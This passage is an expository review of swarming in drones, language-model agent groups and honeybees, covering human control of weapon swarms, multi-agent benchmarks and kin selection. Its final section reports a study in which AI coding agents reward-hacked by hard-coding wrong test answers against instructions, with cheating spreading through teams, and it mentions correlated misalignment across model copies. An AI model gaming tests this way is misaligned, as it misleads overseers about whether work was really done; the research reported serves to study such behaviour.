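| Drones that share data and divide targets | Usually a person approves targets or an area, and the drones decide which of them goes where | Drones may duplicate one another's work, and the person may be unable to withdraw approval |
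| Drones acting on local rules alone | A rule inside each drone, applied to what its sensors detect | The group carries on, but nobody can call it back by radio |

Light shows belong in the first row. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, 1,218 drones drew pictures in the sky, but none of them made any decisions, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. Such a display is weak evidence that a country can field a swarm, however many drones take part.

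A ground station that directs every drone can produce a good plan quickly because it receives all the data. But it needs a lot of radio capacity, and the whole group depends on it, as the U-boats depended on Dönitz's headquarters.

Drones that divide work among themselves need less contact with the ground but still need contact with one another. Suppose ten drones have to photograph ten fields. If they can communicate, they can assign one drone to each field and cover all ten. If their links fail and each drone picks a field at random, each field has a 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 chance of being missed, so on average they cover only six or seven. Counting the drones still in the air would not reveal this loss.

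In CODE, an American project of this kind, unmanned vehicles recommended actions and a human supervisor approved or rejected them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare CODE to a wolf pack or a basketball team, in which each member knows the plan and its own role. The basketball team is the safer comparison, because nobody has shown that wolves know the plan.

Drones that follow only local rules are the most similar to ants. Scharre points out that if they coordinate only by watching one another, as flocking birds do, an enemy cannot break up the group by jamming its communications. But their owner also cannot order them to stop unless they have a receiver, and an enemy can try to jam that receiver or fake the order.

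### What armed forces have used in combat

In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that robot swarms were not yet operational and that the technology was "rather brittle". In May 2021 Israel used a group of drones in combat against Hamas. Hälterlein writes in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025) that the drones searched for targets and relayed information. Their manufacturer, Elbit Systems, claimed that they showed "adaptive, complex, collective behaviours".

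Drones have also coordinated attacks in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops were using software from a local company, Swarmer, that let drones decide among themselves when to strike after people had chosen the target. One officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. This is real cooperation and fits the third row of the table, but success with three drones is weak evidence of how three hundred would behave.

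Germany announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine 4,000 HX-2 drones made by the company Helsing. Hälterlein cites the company's claim that several of these drones can assemble into swarms, but neither the claim nor a delivery of the drones is evidence that they have done so in battle.

### What the United States and China have shown

In the best-known American demonstration, in 2016, the Department of Defense released 103 small Perdix drones from aircraft. It said they shared "a distributed brain" and were not following individually programmed paths. A few appeared to crash, and the others rearranged themselves to keep covering the area. The test supports the idea that a group can keep working after losing some of its members, at least when nobody is trying to interfere with it.

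In 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and in 2024 it hired companies to write software that would coordinate hundreds or thousands of them. According to news reports, the programme had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the department was holding a $100 million contest for software that would act as an orchestrator, turning spoken commands into instructions for groups of drones.

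China has made more use of animal names. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 it displayed four-legged "robot wolves", and state television has shown them in exercises with soldiers. Different versions scout, carry supplies or carry weapons. Designers assigned these roles, whereas the simulated predators that learned to hunt together found theirs by trial and error. The robots' appearance at a parade is not evidence that they coordinate with one another, as wolves do or in any other way.

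The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that engineers at Beihang University in China had studied how hawks choose their prey and taught simulated defending drones to single out the most vulnerable attacker. In a simulation with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers. The drones' rule for choosing targets was based on how hawks behave, just as ant colony optimisation was based on how ants behave. The rule may not work outside a simulation, because real opponents can learn what makes a drone look vulnerable and use some drones as bait.

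That same month, Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. "Supervised" could describe any row of the table. The claim would be much more remarkable if the soldier approved every target than if the soldier only started the mission and watched a map.

### Whether anyone can control hundreds of weapons

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Someone has to make these judgements and answer for them, and critics of weapon swarms doubt that anyone could do so for a swarm. The chair of a 2016 UN meeting of experts wrote afterwards that with swarms "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained" over the use of force.

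Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If each of 200 drones needed one human decision every ten minutes, one supervisor would have three seconds per decision. Ten supervisors would have 30 seconds per decision, but the drones would spend more time waiting, and speed is one of the main reasons for using them. An army under pressure would be tempted to let the drones act without a human decision.

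Ekelhof and Persi Paoli agree that directing each robot in a swarm is impossible, and add that trying to would be counterproductive. They know of no general method for predicting a swarm's behaviour from the rules each robot follows. But they deny that the technology inevitably leads to a loss of human control. In their view, people have to control the swarm as a whole instead of each robot.

One way to control a swarm is to set limits in advance on where and when it may operate. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones chose their own paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to think in terms of a "box" instead. People who want this kind of control would also restrict what the drones may attack.

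These limits bound the worst outcome without requiring anyone to predict each movement. How much protection they give depends on what is inside the permitted area. Twenty minutes over empty sea is much less risky than twenty minutes over a town, where a bus may enter the area after the commander has approved it. One limit can also fail while another holds. A drone that receives false navigation signals may leave the permitted area without detecting the error, but its own clock can still end the mission on time.

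Both sides of this dispute can find support in animal groups. Hälterlein argues that a swarm copied from nature also has nature's risks, because the same interactions that let it adapt make it unpredictable. Someone might predict that a group of drones will converge on one of two similar trucks, but not which one, as with ants at two identical branches. If one truck carries soldiers and the other carries refugees, that prediction doesn't help the person who has to decide whether the attack is lawful.

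But robot swarms don't have to be as unpredictable as natural ones. As Scharre notes, people design robot swarms and give them their tasks, so they can leave out a form of feedback that makes the group hard to predict, though this makes the swarm less flexible. Designers can also build in a time limit, which no one can do with ants. The cockroach experiment offers some support for controlling a swarm by setting limits, since the researchers could end a trial without directing each insect. But they had built the arena and knew everything in it, and no commander knows a battlefield that completely.

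The comparison with animals is least useful when two swarms meet. Hälterlein cites concerns that interactions between opposing swarms could unintentionally escalate a conflict. A designer can test a swarm against copies of itself but not against an enemy's secret program. The best-supported predictions about animal groups come from repeated trials with the same species in the same setting, and there are no such trials to draw on when two unfamiliar weapon systems first clash.

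Limits on area, time and target therefore seem a workable way to control weapons used far from civilians, provided that the drones stay within them even when their communication links fail. In a town, these limits leave too many legal judgements to the drones. The number of drones makes this problem harder, but a single drone that chose its own targets there would raise the same objection.

### The decision in Geneva

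Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Swarms have been only a minor topic in these talks. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, the treaty's members agreed to start developing rules. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they settled on this phrase after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

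The wording matters because an "instrument" may or may not be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The talks, which involve 128 countries, will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Under the consensus rule, any one of these countries can block the result.

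Whoever drafts the text will have to decide whether it applies to each drone or to the group. Suppose a person approves five targets and twenty drones then divide them up. The drones attack only approved targets, but the person does not decide which drone attacks which target, or when. A rule that required only human approval of the targets would allow an attack an hour later, even if civilians had arrived by then. A rule that also limited how long an approval lasts would deal with that case, regardless of the number of drones.

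## Language-model agents that are called swarms

Software companies use the word "swarm" as loosely as armies do. A group of AI agents sold under that name resembles a colony of ants or bees to the extent that its members are simple, each acts on local information, the group works without a central controller, and it produces an ordered result that nobody planned.

### Products with "swarm" in the name

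In October 2024 OpenAI released Swarm, a small programming tool that it described as an educational framework for "lightweight multi-agent orchestration". An agent in Swarm is a set of instructions and a list of tools, and it can hand the conversation over to another agent. In a customer-service program, for instance, one agent might work out what the customer wants and another might handle refunds. The programmer decides which agents exist and which handovers they can make, so the system resembles a call centre that transfers callers between departments more than it resembles a beehive. OpenAI has since replaced Swarm with a product that doesn't have "swarm" in its name.

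Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm leaves more to the model, because nobody fixes the sub-agents' roles or workflow in advance. At first the orchestrator, the model that manages the sub-agents, tended to do everything itself, one step at a time, instead of delegating. Early in training, Moonshot therefore rewarded it for delegating, and later shifted the reward towards finishing the task. In early 2026 the company reported that the swarm, managed by the trained orchestrator, scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, against 60.6 per cent for the same model working alone.

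Each of the two meanings of "swarm" now has its own benchmark, and both are called SwarmBench. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) test how well a model directs a swarm of other agents. They find that current models differ substantially in accuracy, speed, cost and the quality of the process. An older SwarmBench, from 2025, tests groups that have no orchestrator.

Some coding systems work more like insect colonies. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), a developer gives one coding agent a 1,400-word prompt, and that agent sets up others that run on a schedule. Their only memory between runs is a shared board, where some agents report problems and others propose fixes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies this kind of arrangement, like shared documents and task queues, as stigmergy. But the prompt divides the work into eight roles, and review and merge agents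 can block any change.

| System | Simple members? | Local information? | No central controller? | Unplanned result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants on a trail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Swarm | No | No, the next agent receives the whole conversation | Yes, but a programmer fixes the handovers | No |
| Moonshot's Agent Swarm | No | Only for the sub-agents | No | Partly, since the orchestrator plans it and no person does |
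| Software factory | No | No, all agents share one board | Yes, but some agents can block others | Partly, since the prompt fixes the roles but not the changes |

None of the three products has simple members, so people can't use ants to predict how the products will behave.

### Boids and ants rebuilt with language models

A more direct test of the comparison is to have a language model follow the rules of an algorithm that already behaves like an animal group. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) did this in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, using OpenAI's framework. They simulated three boids and sent the model three prompts for every step of each boid, one for each flocking rule. In the cohesion prompt, they told the model to "move slightly toward the average position of nearby boids".

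With the language model, thirty trials of five steps each took 1,350 prompts and 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long as the 3.5 seconds an ordinary program needed. The ordinary program's boids (simulated flocking agents) were also better at staying together and keeping their distance from one another, and they varied less from trial to trial.

The 300-fold figure measures the total work more than the delay in a real flock. Each prompt took about 0.8 seconds, so if every robot ran its own model at the same time, a step would take about that long regardless of the flock's size. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would still travel about 16 metres between decisions. Faster models will shorten that distance, but each flocking rule needs only a little arithmetic, which an ordinary program will always do with less computation.

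Rahman and colleagues also rebuilt ant colony optimisation, with a short path and a long one between two points. This time the language model seemed to perform better.

| Share of choices that went to the short path | Early rounds | Middle rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, 18 rounds | 61% | 72% | 73% |
| Language model, 18 rounds | 52% | 87% | 100% |

However, the researchers told the model in the prompt which phase the trial had reached. They instructed it to choose more or less at random in the early rounds and to favour the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance in the late rounds. With an earlier prompt that left out the phase, the model did not explore at all. In a real colony, the shift from trying both branches to using one comes from the feedback between ants and scent. Here the researchers had written that shift into the instructions, so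 the group result was planned. The ordinary algorithm reached about 98 per cent with 200 rounds. It ran 30 trials of 500 rounds in 10 seconds, while the language model took 27 minutes for its 18 rounds.

Rahman and colleagues' system seems less decentralised than they suggest. They regard it as decentralised because each agent forgets everything between calls and responds only to the input it receives, but agents without memory can still be centrally controlled. In the ant version, the agents did not represent individual ants. One chose paths, one added pheromone and one removed it, and an ordinary program passed the results between them.

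In another simulation, ants controlled by language models gathered food at rates comparable to those of rule-based ants when they had careful instructions, and colonies that mixed the two kinds did best. Again, much of this success was due to whoever wrote the instructions.

### Groups that see only what is near them

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes SwarmBench, which gave agents a goal and left them to work out the rules for reaching it. The agents were placed on a grid. Each could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it and could send short anonymous messages to others nearby. Nobody had a map or gave orders. The five tasks were cornering a faster prey, switching a signal on and off in unison, carrying food to a nest, moving as a flock, and pushing a heavy object out of the way.

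None of the 13 models was best at every task. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ever scored above zero at pushing an irregular object. In other tasks, agents crowded into the same corner and blocked one another, or lost track of the nest because they kept only their last five observations. Groups of 16 agents pushed a simpler, square object better than groups of eight, but foraging got worse as the group grew, and groups of 12 did best at pursuit. Crowding had similarly limited Krieger and Billeter's foraging robots.

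The messages helped to predict what an agent would do next, often better than its view of the grid did. But their content had little to do with whether the group succeeded, and the agents' movements predicted success better. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated mainly by watching one another and their surroundings, though the evidence is only a correlation. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their low scores no longer show what language models can do.

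Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained a model for such conditions. Every agent runs the same trained model and receives only its own evidence and signals from its neighbours. It doesn't know how many others there are, and no agent has a name or a role. The signals expire after a few steps, much as scent fades. The researchers used three of the SwarmBench tasks and a test called SILO-BENCH, in which each agent holds a private piece of information and the group has to combine the pieces. The table gives the percentage of SILO-BENCH tasks that groups solved.

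| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Ordinary messages to neighbours | 75 | 67 | 14 |
| A handwritten local rule | 78 | 70 | 15 |
| SwarmSys | 62 | 44 | 27 |
| Waggle | 86 | 79 | 58 |

Ordinary messages and the handwritten rule worked nearly as well with 32 agents as with 16, then collapsed at 64. Tests on only the two smaller groups would have suggested a modest decline. Zou and colleagues attribute the collapse to proposals that repeat one another, conflict or go out of date as they pass through a large group. Giving the agents more rounds to communicate did not close the gap. Even Waggle solved only 17 per cent of the hardest tasks with 64 agents.

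More communication sometimes lowered scores. In the pursuit task, groups of 64 scored 7.0 without messages, 1.0 with ordinary messages and 8.2 with Waggle. But in the task of switching in unison, groups scored zero without messages and 4.2 with Waggle.

Zou and colleagues also tested for lock-in by giving groups evidence against a choice they had already made. Groups using the full method recovered in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for a version trained only to imitate good decisions. When agents could not withdraw a commitment, the recovery rate fell sharply. When the signals did not fade, most groups still recovered but took longer. Honeybees' dances also fade, which probably helps swarms in the same way.

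Waggle is the closest of these systems to a swarm in the strict sense because it keeps its agents from doing most of what a language model ordinarily can. Each agent chooses from a short list of allowed actions, and a fixed program checks each decision and deletes old signals.

### Agents that share a world

Animals in a swarm also change the place they live in. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put hundreds of identical language-model agents into a simulated world. The agents could gather materials, build devices and write programs to run them. The researchers then removed the agents and used the simulator to check whether the devices kept working under disturbances the agents had never encountered. The simulator alone decided whether a device worked, so an agent could not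 improve its score by what it said.

The researchers compared societies of agents that shared a world with the best results from isolated agents. The societies built a broader range of devices, and those devices withstood disturbances better. But isolated agents remained competitive when the aim was to make the single strongest device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that interaction helps most when "performance depends on building and maintaining a technological ecology".

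If each of 300 isolated agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding an exceptional design, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Agents that see one another's work may copy the same early designs, so the group makes fewer independent attempts. But seeing one another's work can help agents build a broad collection of devices, since no agent can build it alone and each device can save the next builder some work.

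The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned these roles, and they changed roles as the collection of devices matured. They usually began to reuse a device after seeing it rather than after hearing about it, which fits the idea of stigmergy. The devices carried far more information than scent does, because an agent could read the program in an old device and run it again. Influence was uneven, with agents clustered around local hubs and a few agents linking the clusters.

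The roles may not have come entirely from the interaction between agents. Language models learn from text full of explorers, builders and managers, so an agent that finds a broken device can draw on descriptions of what a caretaker does. An ant that starts to carry away corpses is guided only by its response threshold and the smell. One could test this by putting agents alone in worlds at different stages and checking whether they take up the same roles.

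Small groups also combine following instructions with working things out for themselves. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that finished the game by writing programs to control their characters. Their instructions let them decide how to divide the work, and they specialised. The instructions also asked for reusable tools and notes in a shared memory, but didn't specify what to build or write down. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands and explained how to avoid it. All four agents used the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

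### Peers against orchestrators

Moonshot's results suggest that an orchestrator helps, although SwarmWorld suggests that a group can work without one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and computing budgets, and found that the best arrangement depended on the task.

| Task | Team with an orchestrator | Team of peers |
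|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better than one agent | Less improvement |
| Searching the web | 0.2% better | 9.2% better |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | Worse | Worse |

On the planning task, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. An orchestrator can divide the analysis of a company among several agents because sales and costs can be studied separately. When each step needs the result of the one before, additional agents mostly add messages. Relative to a single agent, errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked side by side without checking one another, and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator.

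Two coding projects in early 2026 reached opposite conclusions about agents of equal rank. Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with such agents and gave them a shared file where they could see what the others were doing and lock the parts they were working on. The agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor dropped the locks, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had some agents plan the work, others carry it out, and a judge decide whether to continue. Hundreds of agents arranged this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, although line count is a poor guide to the browser's quality.

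At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. No orchestrator assigned tasks. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and usually picked the most obvious one that nobody had taken. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in usage costs, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

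Carlini's agents probably managed without a planner because he had put great effort into the tests. Every agent can see from a failed test what remains to be done, as workers in a nest can from a hungry larva, and from a passed test that the job is finished. A compiler suits this method unusually well because people had already written large collections of tests for C compilers. Where nobody can test the parts separately, agents without a planner have less information about what work remains.

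Buehler (2025) also found an advantage for peers in *MusicSwarm*, where the task was composing music and had no right answer. Identical models each wrote one part of a piece and responded to musical cues the others left. Their pieces scored higher for quality and were more varied than those from a group with one central critic. A single critic's taste may push all the parts in the same direction. This is a drawback in music but may be what a programmer wants in a shared codebase.

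The software factory takes a middle course, with no orchestrator but with agents that approve or reject each change. These agents judge results without planning or directing the work, like the routine that compares tours in later versions of ant colony optimisation.

A group that starts without an orchestrator can also develop its own hierarchy. According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), researchers from the start-up investor Y Combinator gave 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a society. The agents quickly formed hierarchies, created roles such as "sole fertilizer operator" and asked permission for trivial actions. They never had a steady food supply. The four Gemini agents did much better at their own task, but group size may not be the reason, because they also used a different model and had a different goal.

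### Copies that make the same mistake

Carlini's project ran into trouble when it came to compiling the Linux kernel. Until then, the agents had many separate tests to fix. The kernel was one large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it in their own way and overwrote one another's work, getting no further than a single agent would have. Carlini solved the problem by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent met different bugs. Krieger and Billeter had given their robots different thresholds for much the same reason.

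Zou and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two agents choosing a leader follow the same rule, have the same information and make no random choices, either both volunteer or neither does, whatever the rule is. They need something to make them different, such as a random number for each. Ants at a fork already differ because each one's path varies by chance.

Shared mistakes in judgement are harder to fix than shared choices of task. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity and the group takes the average. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of

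N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0 this is simply N. With ρ = 0.1, 300 agents are worth about 10 independent ones, and 3,000 agents are still worth about 10. The limit is 1/ρ, so beyond a certain point a user who pays for more copies gets almost nothing for the money. The correlation depends on the question, and nobody can read it off from the number of agents.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that short tests miss what happens when agents live together for weeks, and presents a simulated town for studying it. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes five such towns of ten agents each, which the company Emergence AI planned to run for 15 days. Agents had to earn credits or run out of energy and die. In the town where all ten ran on GPT, the agents discussed how to cooperate, but none earned a living, and all died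 within seven days. In the Claude town, all ten survived, and 98 per cent of their votes on proposals were in favour.

The uniformity is notable because these agents had different personalities and jobs. But there was only one town for each model, and agents that talk to one another can also pick up each other's habits. Running each agent alone in an otherwise identical town would help separate the effect of the shared model from that of conversation. Mixing the models was not a simple fix, since only three of ten agents survived in the town with all four.

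Copies of a model can come to behave differently if they keep separate memories. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents running on the same model from April to June. The work they did on their own initiative became easier to tell apart over the first weeks and stayed that way, but their conversation remained almost indistinguishable. If that holds more widely, a user who wants a second opinion would do better to have the copies work separately before they talk, since their agreement in a discussion would not confirm the answer.

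### Why local rules predict less than they do for ants

Sumpter and colleagues could predict when locusts would start to march together without knowing anything about a locust's plans. A language-model agent can plan, describe the whole group in words, guess what the others will do and decide to act differently next time. Ants learn too, but an ant can't explain a better way of foraging to the whole colony in words. In the Minecraft game, one warning changed how all four players wrote their programs, so a rule for their behaviour measured in the first 15 minutes would have been wrong for the rest of the run.

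*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) presents a theory of how a group searches for an answer, which predicts a tipping point, and tests it on groups of 40 agents. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the predicted tipping point on every task. For the language-model agents, the researchers had to relax some of the theory's assumptions, because those agents decide for themselves which experiments to run and which ideas to drop.

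The simple-agent approach can still work when language models have few choices. It worked for Ashery and colleagues' letter-matching game, which gave agents only two choices, and Waggle's agents also had few options. The fifty Minecraft players could do almost anything the game allowed, so a model based on local rules would have needed a rule for inventing the job of fertilizer operator.

Predictions of this kind also go out of date faster than predictions about ants. An Argentine ant will probably respond to scent the same way next summer, but a company can replace the model behind every agent overnight. An operator then has to measure the agents' behaviour again, first alone and then in groups as large as the ones that will do the work.

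## Why group members cooperate, and how cheating spreads

A honeybee worker spends her life working for the colony and almost never has offspring. She cannot mate, but she has ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Ratnieks's lecture *Male Production* describes how Visscher tested for workers' sons by breeding colonies in which all the queen's sons were pale and half the workers' sons had the normal colour. After checking thousands of males, he estimated that only about one in 1,000 was a worker's son.

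### Hamilton's rule in a beehive

Natural selection can favour help that costs the helper offspring, because relatives carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition as

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related.

A worker passes half her genes to a son, so she is related to him by 0.5. Half of her own genes came from the queen, and each of those has an even chance of also going to a brother, so she is related to a brother by 0.25. Suppose she can either raise one son or work for the colony so that it raises more of the queen's sons. A brother is worth half as much to her as a son, so r is 0.5 on a scale where her own son counts as 1. With c = 1, working for the colony pays only if it adds more than two brothers. (This leaves out the sisters she also helps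 to raise.)

A worker is also related to other workers' sons, by 0.125 if he is the son of a half-sister, who has the same mother but a different father, and by 0.375 if he is the son of a full sister. She is related to a brother by 0.25, so she gains if she eats a half-sister's egg and the colony raises a brother in its place, but loses if the egg is a full sister's. If n males father equal shares of the workers, her average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.125 + 0.25/n.

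| Males the queen mated with | Average relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to a brother | Does replacing the worker's egg pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Makes no difference |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker would gain both from laying her own eggs and from removing other workers' eggs.

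### Workers that eat one another's eggs

In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers remove eggs laid by other workers. They collected queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring cells of one comb, then put the comb into another hive. An hour later, many of the workers' eggs were gone. All 15 colonies discriminated against workers' eggs.

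This left open whether workers in a normal colony still try to lay. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used an inherited enzyme to identify the mothers of 1,962 male eggs from four full-sized colonies. He estimated that workers laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs (plausible range 4 to 14 per cent), although only about one worker in 10,000 was laying. Other workers removed half of the worker-laid eggs within about 27 minutes. So although the colony looks peaceful, workers have almost no sons because other workers keep removing their eggs.

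Policing also causes little lasting loss of the queen's own eggs. *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* measured untouched eggs over two days and found that workers removed only 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from male cells by mistake. The queen replaced 85 per cent of those, so the lasting loss was about 1.4 per cent. Workers had killed about half of the queen's eggs in earlier tests, but the researchers had moved those eggs with forceps.

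Biologists disagree about why workers police. If relatedness is the reason, policing should be common in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers found it in all seven such species for which they had data, and in seven of 34 others. But workers may also benefit from policing because a colony wastes effort when some of them lay eggs instead of working. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes a survey of 50 species by Rob Hammond and Laurent Keller, who found that queens produce most of the males however closely the workers are related.

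The two surveys may conflict less than they seem, because queens police too. Ratnieks reports that queens do this in 30 of the 34 species where relatedness gives workers no reason to prefer the queen's sons. That could keep workers' sons rare in species where the workers don't interfere. Queen policing works in small nests, such as those of bumblebees, but a honeybee queen can't watch 50,000 workers.

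Policing also seems to discourage workers from laying eggs at all. In Science News, Milius describes a comparison of honeybees and nine wasp species in which fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more thorough, and more did where family ties were closer. If kinship alone stopped workers from laying, fewer should have laid eggs where family ties were closer.

### The Cape honeybee

Policing stops working when workers can produce daughters without mating, as they can in the Cape honeybee of South Africa. Such a daughter is almost a clone of her mother, so other workers are related to her about as closely as to a sister. Because the queen's daughters are also their sisters, workers gain nothing, on relatedness alone, by replacing another worker's egg with one of the queen's.

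Jordan, Allsopp and colleagues (2007), in *Cheating honeybee workers produce royal offspring*, looked at the cells where colonies raise new queens. They swapped queens or brood between colonies so that each queen was unrelated to her workers and genetic tests could tell her offspring from theirs. Of 39 developing queens from seven colonies, 23 were the offspring of workers. Eight of these came from the colony's own workers and 15 from workers that had entered from other colonies.

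In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees north, into the range of another subspecies whose workers police each other by removing eggs laid by other workers. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) found in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that the intruders' eggs escape removal there. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that the intruders do not forage. The host colony therefore dwindles and dies, while the intruders' offspring move on to other nests. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports losses of thousands of colonies a year.

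All these intruders descend from a single worker. They are as closely related to one another as members of a group can be, and they ruin every colony they take over.

### What AI agents have in place of kinship

Hamilton's rule also applies to machines if they inherit traits and compete to pass them on. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or share it equally among the other seven. Robots that scored better were more likely to pass on their "genes", the 33 connection strengths in their neural networks. Over 500 generations, sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. Unrelated robots hardly shared even when the sharer lost very little by it. *Evolutionary robotics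 simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that, in another simulation, robots paired with clones evolved to help them, while robots paired at random actively avoided helping.

Training doesn't usually work like the selection in these simulations, so copies of a language model won't necessarily help one another, even though they share all their weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and so might seem to have an r of 1. Suppose eight copies each have their own task, and one could write a guide that lowers its own chance of success by 10 percentage points but raises each of the others' by 5. On average, the group would complete a quarter of a task more. A developer who selected models by the group's total would favour one that writes guides. If training instead rewards each copy for its own task, it discourages writing the guide, because the other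 copies' extra successes are credited to what those copies did, not to the guide's writer.

So the reward matters more than the similarity of the agents. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* shows how a designer can set the reward in groups of ten robots. Pushing a large token to the wall earned every robot one point, while pushing a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. A large token was therefore worth ten times as much to the group but no more to the individual. But when a reward is shared, members can leave the work to others, as wolves seem to do in large elk hunts.

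Unlike bees, agents also get instructions. An operator can tell two copies of one model to work together, or have one bargain for a buyer and the other for a seller. Outside checks, such as software tests and reviewers, take the place of policing. Worker bees police because they gain from it, whereas an AI reviewer checks because someone set it up to do so.

### Whether copies of a model have a common interest

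The argument that copies of a model share a common interest starts from how similarly they reason. An agent can often predict what a copy would do by asking what it would do itself, which makes it easier to cooperate without exchanging messages. If a model came to value the success of its copies, every copy would probably do so at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment that arises while agents are working might be correlated across copies.

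But two copies of an AI agent told to win the same auction will both bid high because they reason alike, and only one can win. Similar reasoning leads to cooperation only when the copies have compatible goals, which depends largely on their instructions and on what training rewarded. Real cases are hard to interpret. In a forum discussion titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one commenter saw altruism in an agent from OpenAI's July 2026 incident that weighed a gain for the collective against its own task. Another replied that such agents mainly cared about reaching their goals.

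The evidence that copies behave alike is much stronger than the evidence that they have a common interest. Researchers could test for a common interest by letting an agent give up part of its own score to raise another agent's, then comparing how much it gives up for a copy and for a different model that is equally good at the task. Agents that had only learned to be helpful would give up the same amount for both.

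### An experiment on cheating in teams

Cheating can spread among copies even if none of them cares about the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis before collecting data.

Each agent had to write a short program, but one of the tests for it contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. For example, if a test listed 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, an agent could cheat by adding a line that returned 5 only for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent that submitted correct code and failed the test also counted as honest.

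When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of what teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

These teams had started to cheat by themselves. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. The main cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while only four of 68 team agents cheated without it. The low rate of cheating among agents working alone therefore depended on their not being told that passing the visible tests was enough.

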